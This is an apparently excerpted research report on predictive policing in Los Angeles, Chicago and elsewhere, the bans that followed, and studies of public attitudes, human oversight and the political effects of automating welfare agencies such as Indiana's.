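Predictive policing uses past records to forecast where crime will happen, or who will be involved in it, so that police can act beforehand. The systems researchers have studied in the field are statistical models and simple points tables, not generative AI.

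### What the software predicts

PredPol, which the Los Angeles police first used in 2011, is the best-known program for predicting places. It treats a crime somewhat like an earthquake, which makes further shocks nearby more likely for a while. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its forecast for an area at time *t* as

*μ* + Σ *θ* × *ω* × exp(−*ω* × (*t* − *tᵢ*)),

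where *μ* is the area's usual rate of crime and the sum covers every earlier incident, each at its own time *tᵢ*. The average number of further crimes that an incident sets off is *θ*, and *ω* is how quickly the effect fades. The model uses only recorded incidents, so its proxy for a crime is a police record.

The Markup (2021) analysed 5.9 million PredPol forecasts and found that the software tended to pick areas where more Black and Latino people lived. It also reports that PredPol uses no data on race, which the company says rules out the civil rights violations seen with other methods. But in a segregated city, location is strongly correlated with race.

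The first version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List, in 2013, used shared arrests to predict which people would become homicide victims. It counted a link if police had once arrested a person together with somebody who later died in a homicide, and it counted more distant links too. Later versions scored everyone arrested in the previous four years, which came to 399,412 people by July 2018, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). These versions could score somebody arrested for speeding but not a gunshot victim with no arrest record.

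### How a forecast can confirm itself

Suppose drug dealing is equally common in two neighbourhoods, but police have recorded 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second, because they used to patrol the first one more. (These numbers are invented.) The following then happens:

1. The software forecasts that 60% of offences will be in the first neighbourhood, so police send 60 of the next 100 patrols there.
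2. Officers find an offence on half of their patrols in either place, and record 30 in the first and 20 in the second.
3. Adding these to the old records brings the totals to 90 and 60.
4. The first neighbourhood still has 60% of the records, so the software repeats its forecast.

The forecast is wrong, but all the new records fit it. An auditor who compared the two would find the software perfectly accurate.

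Ensign and colleagues prove that the error can also grow. In their model, balls in an urn stand for crime records in two areas, with one colour for each area. An officer draws a ball at random, visits the matching area, and adds another ball of that colour after finding a crime. If the areas have equal crime, the split of patrols between them settles at a level that depends on luck and the starting records. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, all the patrols eventually go to the second.

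The model may take a very long time to reach the extreme. If both areas start with 100 records, the first will have about 53,000 by the time the second has 100,000, and it will still get just over a third of the patrols. Software that stops using old records, as PredPol does, would reach the extreme faster.

The researchers then used estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, to compare the area that had the most police records with two others. The last column of this table shows the results of applying their formula to the same estimates.

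| Compared with | Share of patrols that would match drug use | Share of past records | Long-run share, using only what patrols find | Long-run share, if residents' reports count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area with the second-most records | 57% | 62% | 100% | 60% |
| Randomly chosen area | 61% | 99% | 100% | 66% |

Ensign and colleagues' model has only two areas and a single officer. One area, chosen at random, had seven past records while the other, the busiest, had 609, although estimated drug use in the first was nearly two-thirds as high. In the model, reports from residents remove most of the error, because people can phone the police from a street that no officer has visited. But Ensign and colleagues themselves doubt the model's assumption that residents report crime, and officers find it, in proportion to how much there is.

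In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug records. They found that it would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar. Oakland's police were not using these forecasts, so this was a simulation rather than a field study. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* defends the study by pointing out that the feedback loop doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use. If police find additional crime wherever the software sends them, even representative data will become unrepresentative.

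That description of the mechanism is right, but the size of the effect depends on the crime. The effect is close to its largest for drug possession, which hardly anyone reports, and close to its smallest for car theft, which the owner usually reports. Los Angeles used PredPol only for car theft and for burglary and theft from vehicles, so the Oakland simulation is weak evidence about what happened there.

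Where the feedback loop does operate, it makes a goal harder to dispute. A resident who thinks police should spend less time on drug possession in her neighbourhood has to argue against records that exist because police patrolled there, and nobody has a record of the offences police missed elsewhere. In the welfare cases, a claimant could at least produce payslips from outside the system.

Ensign and colleagues propose that if 90% of patrols go to one area, the police should discard 90% of what those patrols find there before updating the forecast. In simulations, this brought the forecasts back to roughly the split the researchers had chosen as the goal, in which an area with 20% of the crime gets 20% of the police. A city might prefer to put more officers where the crimes are worst, or to send somebody other than police to deal with drug use. The correction would make the software meet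 its goal more closely, but it would not help anyone choose among these goals.

### Chicago's list of people at risk

In late 2013 a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old on the Strategic Subject List with no record of violence, to warn him against committing further crimes. McDaniel later told The Verge that neighbours took him for an informer because of the police visits, and that he was shot twice.

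Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the first version of Chicago's list for RAND. The city would not choose people for the list at random, but police had left some high scorers off it, so the researchers compared the 426 people on it with others who had similar scores, ages and arrest histories. They also interviewed commanders and sat in on management meetings.

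People on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide over the following year. Homicides in the city fell by about four a month after the list began, but the researchers found similar drops when they pretended it had begun in earlier months, so the decline had started before the list. The list included three of the year's 405 homicide victims.

People on the list were 2.88 times as likely as those in the matched group to be arrested for a shooting, which was the only clear difference in outcomes. This figure rests on only nine people on the list and five in the matched group. Police told the researchers that when a shooting happened, officers looked through the list for suspects. The list was supposed to identify likely victims, and apparently no one had decided to change its purpose.

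Commanders had received almost no guidance on what to do with the names. More than two-thirds of the presentations the researchers observed did not mention the list. Fortune (2016) reports that one of the researchers, John Hollywood, blamed the failure more on how Chicago had carried out the programme than on the idea of prediction. He may be right, but when software identifies people of concern and not ways to help them, police are left to use the methods they already know.

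Critics also had trouble because the police kept changing the scoring model. When RAND published its evaluation, the police replied that they had already moved on to version 5. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General, nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5. One district commander thought that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's data confirmed 16%. Scores also appeared in arrest reports and reached prosecutors. Anyone who got a warning visit because of a score could face harsher charges after a later arrest, even with no prior convictions.

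The public saw the data directly only after the Chicago Sun-Times fought a legal battle for it (Upturn, 2017). The police shut the programme down in November 2019, a month after its federal grant ran out. The warning visits continued, with referrals from other sources, and the rule on harsher charges remained.

### Los Angeles from the inside

The sociologist Sarah Brayne spent two and a half years observing and interviewing people in the Los Angeles police, and published her findings in *Predict and Surveil* (2020). She paid particular attention to Operation LASER, which sent extra patrols to certain zones and kept lists of "chronic offenders". A person got five points each for being in a gang, being on parole or probation, having a record of violence, and having been arrested with a handgun, plus one point for each contact with police. Brayne saw a feedback loop, because a high score gave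 officers a reason to stop someone, and the stop then raised the score. She also found that officers disliked being tracked themselves, and that their union had resisted switching on the locators in patrol cars. Livermore values this kind of friction, but the officers were protecting their own privacy, not that of the people they stopped.

Fieldwork like Brayne's can show how officers use a system and what they think of it, but not how often something happens. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) gives some counts. Among people whose points the database broke down, most had fewer than five points for police contacts, so the feedback loop Brayne describes can explain little of their scores. A few had between 20 and 45. Under the 2017 rules, 45 contacts added as many points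 as nine arrests for violent crime.

Many officers ignored the points. Two of the eight police areas that the inspector general's staff visited did not use them, and 112 of the 637 people in the database had a score of zero. Officers who went looking for people on the list failed to find them about 70% of the time.

The inspector general also could not determine the programme's aim. Its designers had wanted to "extract" offenders from neighbourhoods, while later documents suggested that the aim was to deter them. An arrest achieves the first aim but arguably shows that deterrence has failed. Having an unclear aim is a different problem from having software that follows its goal too closely, but it also makes dispute harder, because officials can defend the programme by whichever aim suits the evidence.

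PredPol had a clear goal of reducing vehicle crime by making officers visible in the right places. In January 2019, police cars made 24,247 visits to the boxes it marked for patrol, but 74% lasted less than a minute. The most-visited box, with 458 visits, contained a police building. An officer who drives through a box in 30 seconds will not record much crime there, which is another reason to doubt that a strong feedback loop was operating in Los Angeles.

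Earlier trials had been more favourable to the software. In one study, crime was almost twice as likely in the places the algorithm chose as in those police analysts chose. Patrols based on the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4%, about twice the reduction from patrols based on the analysts' choices. PredPol's developers co-wrote that study. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, found no significant difference between the two methods in the proportion of arrests that were of minority residents. Both studies compared the software with analysts who also used crime records, so they cannot show whether the two methods shared a bias.

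### The campaign and the bans

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group, published a report against predictive policing in May 2018 and asked for an official review, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. That summer the civilian commission that oversees the police held a hearing and invited some of the harshest critics to give formal presentations, MyNewsLA reports. The commission then ordered a review by the inspector general. The police suspended their chronic offender list in August.

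The department first planned to fix the list by dropping gang membership and police contacts from the selection criteria and letting people find out that they were on it and appeal. In April 2019, as protesters interrupted the commission's meeting, the police chief, Michel Moore, ended the list instead. According to Audacy's *LAPD to End of Controversial Data Collection Program*, he said the department would not use programmes that failed to produce results. He kept PredPol with some changes, and in October he rejected the claim that it unfairly targeted Latino and Black neighbourhoods, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019).

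Moore ended PredPol too in April 2020, citing the pandemic's effect on the budget. Chicago's list had also ended when its funding ran out. In both cities the critics got the result they wanted, but the police conceded little of the critics' argument, and no law prevented a similar programme from starting later. The coalition argued in 2021 that the new data-led strategy in Los Angeles continued much of the old one.

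Some cities passed laws banning predictive policing. Santa Cruz, an early user of PredPol, did so in June 2020, and Oakland followed that winter. New Orleans banned it in December 2020, along with facial recognition. Police there had used prediction software from the data company Palantir for about six years before The Verge revealed it in 2018, and members of the city council had not known about it.

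In July 2022, with violent crime rising, the New Orleans council loosened the city's ban and allowed police to use facial recognition again for serious cases. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that officers had since been receiving live facial recognition alerts from a private camera network, which the new rules did not permit. This reversal concerned identifying people, not predicting crime, but the politics were similar because fear of crime made the ban hard to defend.

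### Oversight or refusal

Opponents of predictive policing want different things. Since 2016, the American Civil Liberties Union has campaigned for laws that require a public hearing and then council approval before police acquire surveillance technology. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition opposes such laws. It wants to abolish these programmes, and thinks hearings and annual reports mostly make surveillance look respectable.

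In *From access and transparency to refusal*, James, Hynes and colleagues (2023) make a general case for refusal, arguing that transparency gives people knowledge but not the power to act on it, and that people who fix a system take for granted that it should exist. Their example is a plan by a sister company of Google to build a sensor-filled district in Toronto. Opponents worried about privacy, but resolving those worries would not have given them a city they wanted. A group of about 30 residents grew to more than 1,000, and the company withdrew in 2020, citing the pandemic.

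In this report's terms, oversight usually deals with a rule and refusal with a goal. For example, the inspector general's oversight recommendations cover written guidelines, training, appeals and better data. A department could follow them all without ever discussing whether it should keep lists of people who are not wanted for any crime.

Refusal has its own difficulties. The coalition needed information to persuade anyone, and much of the most damaging information came from the review it had requested. Refusal may also lead to something worse. Patrols continue after a forecast ends, and a commander who picks streets from memory may be just as biased and much harder to check. An abolitionist could reply that this comparison assumes the patrols must go somewhere, which the coalition disputes. That disagreement is more about policing than software, and no audit of PredPol could resolve it.

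In Los Angeles, the campaign to abolish predictive policing and the review of it helped each other. Demands for abolition gave officials a reason to order the review, which found so little evidence of benefit that abolition became easier to defend.

### Britain and the United States in 2025 and 2026

Britain has been moving towards more crime prediction. Amnesty International UK reported in *Automated Racism* (2025) that almost three-quarters of police forces had used it, 32 to predict where crime would happen and 11 to predict who would commit it. Amnesty called for a ban. In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch revealed that the Ministry of Justice was studying whether data could help predict who would kill. The ministry said the project was only research. Siân Berry, a Green MP, proposed a ban in June, but the House of Commons passed that year's policing bill without it.

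The British government announced in August 2025 that it wanted an interactive map predicting where crime would happen to be in use across England and Wales by 2030. In a January 2026 white paper, it promised £115 million over three years for AI in policing. The European Union, by contrast, has since February 2025 banned AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover most predictions of where crime will happen. German judges have separately limited police data analysis.

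The United States has no national ban on predictive policing, so the rules vary by city. PredPol changed its name to Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023, but SoundThinking, a larger police technology company, took over some of its staff and patents and sells its own software for directing patrols. Many local campaigns now target cameras that read number plates, and Austin and Evanston both ended their camera programmes in 2025. Prediction is becoming harder to single out as a product because companies can sell it as one feature of a larger system.

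### Whether prediction narrowed the debate

There is some evidence that predictive policing weakened political disputes over policing. The official reviews mostly asked whether the software was accurate, whether it reduced crime and whether police used it consistently. Researchers asked whether it was biased. If PredPol had passed all these tests, the reviewers would have had few objections left, and a resident who simply wanted fewer patrols would have had a weaker case than before.

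But the software also gave critics something specific to attack. Police analysts had been marking hot spots on maps for years, and a detective's hunch about a young man follows no published formula that critics can examine. LASER had a name, a budget and a points table, and anyone who read the table could see that being stopped by police counted against a person. Within months of the hearing, the department proposed removing that item. This supports the view that a written rule is easier to dispute than a habit.

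It is less clear how far the dispute extended to the goal of policing. Los Angeles gave up two programmes, but Moore still wanted to concentrate police in certain places. A much broader argument about what police are for broke out in 2020, but it followed a police officer's murder of George Floyd in Minneapolis. Santa Cruz passed its ban a month after the murder. Campaigners against predictive policing had prepared for that moment, and it is hard to say how many of the bans would have passed without it.

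The places in this record are also unusual. Los Angeles has a civilian commission, an inspector general and a group that had campaigned against police surveillance for years, and Chicago has a newspaper willing to go to court. Most towns have none of these. Plainfield, New Jersey, bought PredPol with little public argument and hardly used it. The Markup checked 23,631 of PredPol's 2018 forecasts for Plainfield and found that fewer than 100 matched a crime that police later recorded. Nobody in Plainfield had to campaign for the software's removal, and outsiders know about the case only because reporters found the company's data on an unsecured server.

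## Experiments, surveys and studies of political participation

Campaigns against police software leave a record of who objected, but most people who deal with an automated agency never join a campaign, and their silence is hard to interpret. Researchers have therefore asked people what they would accept, tested how they react to a chance to appeal, and checked whether they vote after dealing with a welfare office.

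### Trading accuracy for speed

*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three online studies with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In two of them, participants said whether they preferred a public servant or an AI program to handle a claim for welfare benefits. The program was usually faster but wrongly rejected more claims. In one American question, for example, the public servant took eight weeks and the program took seven, but the program made 5% more false rejections. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). In the third study, they chose between two AI programs.

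| | United States, February 2022 | Britain, September 2022 | United States, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 | 800 |
| Share claiming benefits | 20% | 48% | 50% |
| Choice | Public servant or AI | Public servant or AI | One of two AI programs |
| Extra false rejections people would accept | 2.4 percentage points per week saved | 5 points per week saved | 0.2 points per 1% of waiting time saved |

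The two American results agree closely. A week is 12.5% of an eight-week wait, so it would be worth about 2.5 points in the third study. The British participants accepted twice as many errors per week, perhaps because their version assumed a four-week wait, of which a week is a quarter.

These exchange rates look more precise than they are. If public servants wrongly reject 10% of claims, a program that makes "5% more false rejections" could wrongly reject 15% or 10.5%, and participants may have read the phrase in different ways.

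Benefit claimants liked the AI program less than other people did, by an average of 5.9 points on the 100-point scale in the first American study and 5.7 in the British one. The gap is small, but it appeared at every combination of speed and accuracy. In the third study, claimants gave accuracy nearly as much weight as other people did but speed only about half as much, which is surprising because claimants are the ones waiting for the money. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about something else that other people fail to recognise.

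Some participants had to answer as they thought a member of the other group would. Non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants were to let AI decide, by 6.4 points in the first American study and 4.2 in Britain, where the researchers paid three pence for each answer within five points of the truth. British claimants guessed non-claimants' views almost exactly, but American claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points. The evidence that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them therefore comes mainly from the British study. There was no good evidence that knowing a claimant or having claimed another benefit made non-claimants' guesses more accurate.

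An official who has never claimed benefits might therefore try to represent claimants and still accept more automation than claimants want. Opinion polls would not correct the mistake. If one-fifth of a sample are claimants, the average answer is four times as close to the view of non-claimants as to that of claimants. A government could therefore follow public opinion and never notice that claimants disagreed.

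The participants were volunteers from an online panel, and none of them stood to lose a benefit. The researchers collected the first two sets of answers before ChatGPT came out, and they did not say what kind of system the "AI program" was. They never offered a program that made fewer mistakes than a public servant, though this is now realistic for some tasks. When the British program was exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant, participants still leaned slightly towards the human, averaging 45.4.

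British participants who disliked a trade-off also tended to say that adopting it would reduce their trust in the government. But they answered the two questions one after the other, so this is weak evidence of how trust would change if a government adopted the trade-off.

### When automated decisions seem legitimate

In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin (2022) asked participants to rate the legitimacy of various public decisions made by a human or an algorithm. They presented the decisions in vignettes, short invented descriptions whose details they varied at random. The ratings depended on how important the decision was. Putting a human in charge of the algorithm raised the ratings, most of all for important decisions such as parole, policing and healthcare. Participants also judged human decision-makers more harshly than algorithms for the same mistakes.

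Human oversight improved the ratings even for systems described as likely to make significant errors. An agency could therefore win acceptance for a bad system by adding an official who corrects none of its errors. This illustrates why Stone and Mittelstadt warn against treating public approval as proof of legitimacy.

*The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023), which covered the area around Pittsburgh, also found that acceptance depends on the subject. Residents were more concerned about algorithms in criminal justice and social services than in transportation, where 71% approved of them. Only a small share knew that governments used such tools at all, though awareness was nearly three times as high among those who had dealt with a local agency. Yet 56% said they were aware of how public algorithms affected them. Many residents probably had only a vague idea of what they were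 being asked about.

Some surveys ask about replacing politicians. IE University in Madrid reported in 2021 that 51% of Europeans would support giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm. Support reached 66% in Spain, while 69% of British respondents were opposed. In the university's 2019 survey, only a quarter of Europeans favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. Opinion may have shifted in two years, but the later question also proposed removing some members of parliament, which many voters may favour regardless of AI.

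*Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, 2020) tested a similar idea in an experiment with 572 people. Participants tended to see decisions as illegitimate if an AI system made them alone. They rated the procedures and results of a system combining AI with elected institutions about as highly as those of the existing system, but still thought the existing system was the most democratic. People can apparently judge how well a system decides separately from how much say it gives them, a distinction that a single poll question about algorithms in parliament can't capture. These studies all predate ChatGPT, and regular use of chatbots could since have moved opinion in either direction.

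### What a chance to appeal changes

Designers often propose appeals and human oversight to make automated decisions fairer. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people think these measures do so. Its 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional customer whose bank had rejected a loan application. The story had 24 versions, which differed in whether the bank explained its decision, whether a human expert oversaw the algorithm, whether Kim could appeal, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. Each participant read one version and rated it on a scale from −3 to 3.

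A right to appeal made the process seem clearly fairer. It accounted for about 14% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained. Most of the improvement came from the obvious point that an appeal lets somebody correct a mistake. Participants were much less convinced that it gave Kim any power:

| Average rating | No appeal | Kim can contest the decision | Kim can contest the decision-maker |
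|---|---|---|---|
| Kim has a voice in the process | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim can influence the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

All these averages are below zero. The appeal reduced the feeling that Kim had no say without removing it.

Human oversight made no detectable difference to how fair the process seemed. The data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one. If anything, participants thought the process was slightly less consistent and more biased with human oversight, though this was an unplanned comparison. These results conflict with Waldman and Martin's. People may want a human involved in a parole decision but see little use for one in a loan application, or they may respond differently to banks than to governments.

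In the British study of welfare claims, Dong and colleagues also tested the effect of appeals by telling half the participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant. These participants believed it, but their preference between the AI program and the public servant did not change by a statistically significant amount. The two findings on appeals are compatible, since people can regard a process as fairer and still prefer to avoid it, for instance because a family that wins its appeal has usually gone without money in the meantime.

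An earlier experiment on appeals, by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues, found that none of the designs it tried made decisions seem fairer, so how an appeal works may matter a good deal. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects’ Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked what people need to contest decisions by public AI systems. People wanted help making sense of the decision, support in challenging it, and clarity about who was responsible, none of which an online form with an "appeal" button provides.

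These experiments measure how people judge an appeal that they read about. No participant had to find payslips from five years earlier or wait months for a hearing, whereas in Robodebt very few people got as far as the tribunal. An agency could make its decisions look fairer by advertising an appeal that hardly anyone manages to use. Kim's appeal also covers only one loan. If Kim thought that the bank should not count education or the number of dependents, neither version of the appeal would clearly let Kim get the rule changed. Experiments of this kind have largely not studied disputes over rules and goals.

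### Whether officials notice mistakes

An official who can override software has to recognise when it is wrong. Psychologists have found that people tend to follow software despite signs that it is mistaken (automation bias), but also tend to reject its advice even when it is more accurate than a human's (algorithm aversion). *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reviews evidence that complex tasks and time pressure make people rely too much on software, and that having to answer to others makes them more careful.

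*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three Dutch experiments on public decisions. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that gave them reason to doubt it. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert, so neither found that people defer to machines in particular.

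In the second study, however, participants were more likely to follow a prediction if it matched a stereotype about the person's group, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Participants did the same with a human expert's advice, so the algorithm did not create the prejudice. But an override would not have protected the people being judged, because participants rejected advice mainly when it contradicted what they already believed.

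The third study, of 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits affair, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, a public dispute had improved how officials throughout the government used software, including many who had nothing to do with childcare benefits. The civil servants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

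Field evidence is rarer. Staff in Allegheny County used a predictive score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave them some wrong scores, which *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* later compared with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They also had the callers' accounts and the families' records, so they did not depend on the score to see that a child was in danger.

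Polish job centres used a fixed scoring formula to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help each person could get. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that clerks changed the result in fewer than one case in 100. This is more likely because clerks lacked the time or information to disagree than because the formula was excellent.

The contrast suggests that human oversight works when the human has knowledge that the software lacks, as HMRC's experienced staff did when they checked payroll records. Better software may gradually weaken this safeguard. A predictive score leaves a lot out, but a generative system can process the whole file, including the caller's account, and write a persuasive summary. An official who reads only the summary has no independent basis for doubting it.

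Newer experiments on human oversight of AI often concern national security. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), for example, compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with help from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. If this pattern holds for civilian officials, a short course on AI could make them worse at oversight. That is a guess, because officials have to manage caseloads and talk to claimants, and the participants in the experiment did not.

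The Allegheny staff protected some families from a faulty score, but they may also have hidden the fault, like the caseworkers who quietly bent the heating-grant rule.

### What people learn from a welfare office

How an agency treats people may also affect what they do as citizens. Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the effect of a public programme on the later political views and participation of the people it touches. Bussi, Dupuy and Van Ingelgom describe three ways a programme can have this effect in *Do social policy change impact on politics?* A benefit gives people money and time, which make it easier to take part in politics. Dealing with the agency teaches them how government works and how it regards people like them. Over the long run, a programme can change what people believe the state owes them.

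The best-known study of what people learn from dealing with an agency is *Lessons of Welfare* (Soss, 1999), which compared clients of two American programmes, largely through long interviews. Aid to Families with Dependent Children gave cash to poor families, mostly single mothers, supervised by caseworkers who could ask about nearly anything. Social Security Disability Insurance paid people who had worked and could no longer do so, and it treated the payment as a right. Mothers on family aid came to see the agency as hostile and thought speaking up was pointless or risky. Disability clients thought their agency was fair and would respond to them.

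Clients then applied these lessons to government in general. A mother who had learned that complaining to her caseworker achieved nothing saw little reason to expect more from a politician. If Soss is right, an agency can weaken political dispute far beyond its own decisions, and the damage would not appear in its complaint statistics because the people affected have stopped complaining.

The programme that discouraged people gave caseworkers more discretion, and the mothers felt powerless because they depended on a caseworker's goodwill, which Pettit would call domination. This is therefore not necessarily a warning against replacing caseworkers with software. Software that paid the mothers promptly under rules they could read might have made them feel less powerless, though software that cut them off without a reason would presumably have made them feel as powerless as the caseworkers did.

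Most later research also links supervision and sanctions to lower participation. Bussi and colleagues cite a comparison of three American programmes by Sarah Bruch, Myra Marx Ferree and Soss, in which the successor to family aid harmed participation much more than public housing or Head Start, a preschool programme that involves parents in running it. In England, Sara Watson found that conditions such as having to accept low-paid work reduced participation among people on means-tested benefits but increased it among people who had earned their benefits through contributions. Bussi and colleagues therefore advise against applying American findings directly to Europe, where benefits are generally more generous.

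All these comparisons have the weakness that the programmes serve different people. Someone who worked for 20 years before becoming disabled probably already voted more often than a 22-year-old mother with no savings. Ternullo explains in *The Electoral Effects of Social Policy* that researchers have therefore struggled to separate a programme's effects on people from differences in who joins it.

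### Turnout when governments give or take away benefits

In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for a limited number of new places in Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Katherine Baicker and Amy Finkelstein (2019), in *The Impact of Medicaid Expansion on Voter Participation*, found that gaining coverage raised turnout in that year's presidential election by two to three percentage points, or about 7% of its usual level. They found no sign that the effect lasted into later elections.

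Ternullo looked for a similar effect in the 1930s, when the federal government began to share the cost of Old-Age Assistance, a programme for elderly people with almost no money. Some states expanded it more than others. In counties with many elderly residents, an average increase in payment size raised presidential turnout by 0.93 percentage points between 1932 and 1940. Covering a larger share of elderly people had no effect. Expanding the programme did not lower turnout, even though applicants faced intrusive questions from caseworkers and contemporaries saw the programme as deeply shameful. A large enough payment apparently made up for much of the humiliation, which is evidence against giving too much weight to how an agency treats people.

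The programme reduced Franklin Roosevelt's vote in Republican-leaning counties, because the elderly people it helped to vote tended to be Republicans. It did not make its recipients grateful to him for signing it into law.

A Finnish experiment, by contrast, suggests that how the state treats people affects their political participation. In 2017 and 2018 Finland paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month with no conditions. Other unemployed people could get about the same amount, but had to look for work and report to an office. The unconditional payments raised turnout in local elections by about three percentage points, and by six to eight points among people who vote only occasionally. The increase continued into national elections after the payments ended. Recipients also trusted politics more and were more confident that they could affect it. Some were better off too,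 because they could keep the money if they found a job, but the main difference was that the state had stopped checking up on them.

The Finnish result matters for automation because it involved less bureaucracy rather than friendlier bureaucracy. A government might increase participation by using software to pay people automatically, without forms or interviews, but might reduce it by using software to check them more often.

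Losing a benefit does not always make people withdraw from politics. Thiemo Fetzer's *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019) found that people and places that lost more from British benefit cuts after 2010 moved further towards the UK Independence Party. The people who lost money also became more dissatisfied with politics. They could vote for a party that was not responsible for the cuts, although its main cause was leaving the European Union rather than restoring benefits. Opposition of this kind can be powerful without showing a government which rule people want changed.

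### Indiana's automated welfare offices

Indiana provides the best evidence on how automation affects the people who depend on an agency. In December 2006 the state gave IBM a 10-year, $1.3 billion contract to modernise its welfare offices. Governor Mitch Daniels wanted to reduce fraud and costs. Before the change, a local caseworker guided each family through the process. Afterwards, people applied online or by telephone, a computerised queue assigned tasks, and callers reached a different worker each time. State officials still made the final decisions. The system combined workflow software with call centres and included nothing that people would now call AI.

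Indiana's welfare automation reached 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 in May. The state then halted the rollout because the system worked so badly, leaving 33 of its 92 counties untouched. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, used this partial rollout to measure the effect of automation, with records on nearly 3 million recipients. They compared how enrolment changed in counties with and without automation. In a hypothetical case, if enrolment rose by 10% where caseworkers stayed and fell by 5% where they left, the estimated effect would be about 15 percentage points. This assumes that enrolment in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, as it had for 18 years before the change.

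| Programme | How often recipients must renew | Fall in enrolment after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Cash aid for families | Every 6 months | 24% |
| Food stamps | Every 6 to 12 months | 15% |
| Medicaid | Every 12 months | 4% |

The system kept out new applicants at a similar rate in all three programmes. The difference between the programmes came from enrolled people who lost their benefit at renewal, which some programmes required more often than others. At each renewal, the agency could lose a document. About 11,000 documents were waiting to be processed by December 2007, and nearly 283,000 by early 2009.

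The people who dropped out at renewal tended to be the neediest, with lower incomes, less education and more disabilities. Those who failed to enrol at the start were less needy. Four years after the state scrapped the system, Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower in the affected counties than in the others.

Indiana also shows how an agency can make its decisions hard to dispute without abolishing any right to dispute them. Workers often assumed that a mistake on a form was the claimant's fault and treated it as a refusal to cooperate. The resulting notices never said what the mistake was, so people had to guess what to correct. They could appeal or apply again, but either could take months. One woman lost her benefits because she had missed a telephone interview while in hospital with terminal cancer, although she had called to explain.

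The Nation reports that more than a million Indiana residents had lost or failed to get benefits by 2009, with denials up 54% on the previous three years. A recession was driving more people to apply during that period, so Wu and Meyer's estimates are a better guide to the system's effects. Those estimates cannot separate the effects of the software from those of the other changes that came with it, such as a private contractor, undertrained call-centre workers and the loss of personal caseworkers. A modern AI agent could at least answer every call, which would have solved one of Indiana's worst problems, but it would not necessarily have told people why they had lost their food stamps.

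Daniels won re-election in November 2008, while the system was running in 59 counties. A year later he cancelled the contract, calling the plan a "flawed concept that simply did not work out in practice". The state replaced the system with one that combined the new technology and local caseworkers. So complaints reached someone who could change the rule, about two years after the first counties switched over. The governor changed the method but still aimed for a cheaper system with less fraud.

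### The study that nobody has done

Wu and Meyer measured enrolment, not political activity. The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody appears to have tested directly whether automating an agency changes how many people vote, complain or protest. The claim that automation weakens political disputes assumes that automation changes how people experience an agency, and that this experience changes what they do in politics. There is reasonable evidence for each step separately, but it comes from different programmes, countries and decades.

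*Administrative Burden's Mass Political Effects* (2025), probably the closest work so far, examines how states' administration of Medicaid and elections affects turnout. Most earlier studies looked only at who received a benefit, or at one place or time. But burdens can come from paper forms as well as software, so research on administrative burdens in general cannot isolate the effect of automation.

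Indiana held an election while about two-thirds of its counties had the new system, so researchers could match welfare recipients to the lists of who voted. One plausible non-psychological link between the system and turnout is voter registration. A 1993 federal law requires public assistance offices to offer registration to people who apply for or renew benefits, so a system that drives people away also reduces the number who get the offer.

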